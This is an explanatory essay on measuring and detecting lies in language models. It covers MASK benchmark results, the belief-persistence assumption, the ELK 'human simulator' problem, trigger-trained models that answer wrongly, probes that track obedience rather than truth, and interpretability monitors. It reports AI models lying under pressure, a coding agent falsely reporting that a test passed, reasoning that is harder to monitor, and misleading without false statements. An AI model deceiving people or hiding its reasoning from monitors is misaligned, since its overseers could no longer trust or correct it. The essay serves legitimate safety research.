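An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, but not if it is evasive or the model has no belief on the matter. The researchers avoided opinions, obvious fiction and prompts that cite new evidence, since new evidence could change what the model believes.

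In March 2025, the share of examples on which models lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it counts evasion the same as an honest answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore scored 73%, although no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a belief and committed to an answer, it lied at least 37% of the time. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

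Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and the pipeline agreed with their labels on 86.4% of them. They also gave GPT-4o a follow-up prompt meant to remove the pressure and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the pipeline's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This is reassuring, but the replies come from the same model, and we have to trust them for the same reason that we trust its neutral answers.

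### When a contradiction is a lie

The benchmark shows only that two outputs disagree. To call one of them a lie, we must assume that the neutral answer reports the model's belief and that the model still has that belief when it answers under pressure. We call this assumption **belief persistence**.

For yes/no claims, let *d* be the share on which the model's statement under pressure differs from its neutral answer, and *m* the share on which the neutral answer differs from what the model believes under pressure. A statement contradicts the belief if exactly one of these differences occurs, so the share of dishonest statements is at least |*d* − *m*| and at most *d* + *m*. If *d* is 27% and *m* is at most 10%, the model is dishonest on 17% to 37% of the claims. Without a limit on *m*, the dishonesty rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

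In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks about a breach that the agent wants to hide. Smith and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod posture and steady voice before assuring the president that everything was secure. MASK would label this dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a story, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying. The model may well still hold its belief, but the statement isn't really its own assertion. When told it could stop role-playing, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again. More generally, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a real user.

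Researchers can also choose by definition which belief counts as the model's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measures lying against a model's "default belief", which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. If the model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, that counts as a lie, because a user sees the same false content whatever the reason. This makes sense for catching false content, but it treats role-play as lying. If lying were measured against the persona's belief instead, the same sentence would not be a lie, and no amount of data can show which definition is right.

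**Changed context.** Smith and colleagues also told Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this claim, though strong evidence or jailbreak-like prompts could do it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They suggest that the original prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and anyone who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly label it a lie. The evidence is suggestive, but "pretend" might be a weaker instruction.

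Suppose a model believes that a bridge opened in 1932 but tells everyone 1934, however they ask. MASK would record 1934 as both the model's belief and its statement, and would classify the model as honest but inaccurate. A model that sincerely believes 1934 would give the same answers. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model is least reliable when it is keeping up a lie, which is when an overseer most needs to know what it believes.

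Role-play and changed beliefs make the measured lying rate too high, while consistent lies make it too low. Without an assumption about how often each occurs, the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate.

### The argument from eliciting latent knowledge

Instead of inferring a model's beliefs from its answers, an overseer could try to train the model to report them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a basic obstacle to this in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

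In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI could predict this in detail, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong. The overseers therefore train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward the reporter for giving the same answers people give.

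Two very different reporters would do well. A direct translator reports what the AI knows. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that. With some invented numbers:

| Scenes | Where the diamond is | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with no theft | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
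| 90 with a visible theft | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 10 with a hidden theft | Gone | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

If the overseers train only on the 990 scenes that people label correctly, both reporters score 100%, and more scenes of the same kind won't distinguish them. If the overseers also include the ten that people mislabel, the human simulator still scores 100% but the direct translator scores 99%, so training favors the wrong reporter.

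Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about probes trained on labeled facts. A probe might learn to detect "true", or it might learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Researchers can add examples to rule out some of the alternatives, but they can only add statements whose truth they know. They therefore can't rule out every alternative without giving up accurate labels.

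One reply is for the overseers to stage some thefts by swapping the diamond themselves, so they know it is gone even though the video looks normal. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the overseers and everything they know. That reporter would again differ from an honest one only where the overseers themselves are fooled.

Another reply is that training might favor the direct translator because it is simpler. It only has to read out what the AI already knows, while the simulator also has to model a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu objected that translation could be harder if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, and they wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Their argument shows that labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show that training will usually produce a dishonest one.

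### Models trained to answer wrongly

Experiments can test which kind of reporter training tends to find. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on labeled prompts where the models answered correctly. On those prompts, a probe that tracked the truth would give the same answers as one that tracked what the model was about to say. The two would differ on prompts containing "Bob", where the model's answers are wrong.

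The probes mostly followed the truth. The models' outputs separated true from false less well with Bob than without him, and the best probing method recovered 89% of that gap. When trained on easy questions and tested on harder ones, it still recovered 75%. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the argument, because probes trained on labels from one context detected knowledge that was missing from the model's answers in another.

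It is less clear that these models were lying. Smith and colleagues note that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might know its answer is false, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The researchers also knew the correct answers to all the questions, so they could check the probes. That check isn't possible for the hidden thefts that worried Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

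Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later tried to verify these beliefs in *Did you lie?* They concluded that most existing models trained to lie don't clearly believe the opposite of what they say. They trained 13 new ones that write out their reasoning, looked in that reasoning for evidence of the opposite belief, and checked that it carried over to situations outside the training data. Among ordinary models told to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on models trained to lie.

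The study by von Klinski and colleagues suggests what some detectors may be tracking instead. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes and some variations. The table shows some results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

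| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its original prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
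| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The scores in the first column overstate how well the probes separate true answers from false ones. Every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed an assistant's, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. In the next column, both kinds of answer follow the same prompt, and two of the probes fall below chance.

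The obedience test pairs a right answer that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. One prompt, for example, requests the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The older probes in the table mostly scored the wrong answer higher, so they had probably learned something closer to obedience than to truth. The new probe's training data separated obedience from truth by including prompts that ordered the model to answer incorrectly. Its perfect score on this test is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best on the characters' answers.

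Extra labels can thus rule out a rival explanation once somebody has thought of it, but others remain. With Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The experiment also can't show whether the new probe tracks truth or belief. The researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, so the true answer was always the one it believed. To separate the two, they would need questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken. On those questions, the probe should match the model's wrong answer if it tracks belief and the correct answer if it tracks truth.

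### Why labeled examples of deception are scarce

Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies and of honest statements, which an answer key doesn't provide. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence.

Simple habits can look like strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may be trying to make the owner believe something or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a response to a name, without any aim of deceiving her. Distinguishing habit from strategy requires testing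 many variations of the situation, and each variation may change the model's beliefs or prompt it to play a role.

Researchers have several ways to get better labels, each with its own weakness:

- **Written reasoning.** If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is fairly clear. But treating every other case as honest would miss deception that the model doesn't write down. This is becoming a bigger problem. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
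- **Implanted beliefs.** Researchers can train a model on documents that describe a false fact as true, then train it to deny that fact. They still have to check that it acquired the belief, which is harder once it has learned to hide it.
- **Actions.** An agent's behavior may contradict what it says. If a coding agent reads that a test failed, starts fixing the fault and then reports that the test passed, its actions are good evidence that it knew better. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, but warn that real tasks also allow many innocent explanations.

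Labels for lies wouldn't cover all deception either. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's illness.

### What interpretability tools add

Tools that examine a model's internal workings can sometimes distinguish between explanations that its answers leave open. When a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them do harm, models often give a wrong answer, which looks like a lie. But Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive them.

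Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered 129 such questions, each with two options. Its accuracy was 100% without the harmful statement and 48.1% with it. They found that features related to harm and refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Guessing would give about 50%, while a model that knew the answers and always tried to mislead would score close to 0%. The 48.1% result therefore looks more like a failure to retrieve the answer than an attempt to mislead, though an average could hide a mixture of both. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

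Other tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to beliefs the model seemed to hold but hadn't stated, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

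The training uses no labels and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. As with peer prediction, a private code that the second copy can decode could in principle earn the same reward. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training, and an overseer can test them by changing the prompt and checking whether the description changes as expected. Such tests make a description more credible, but they depend on knowing what the model should believe under each version of the prompt.

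In the December 2026 update for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that the company now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
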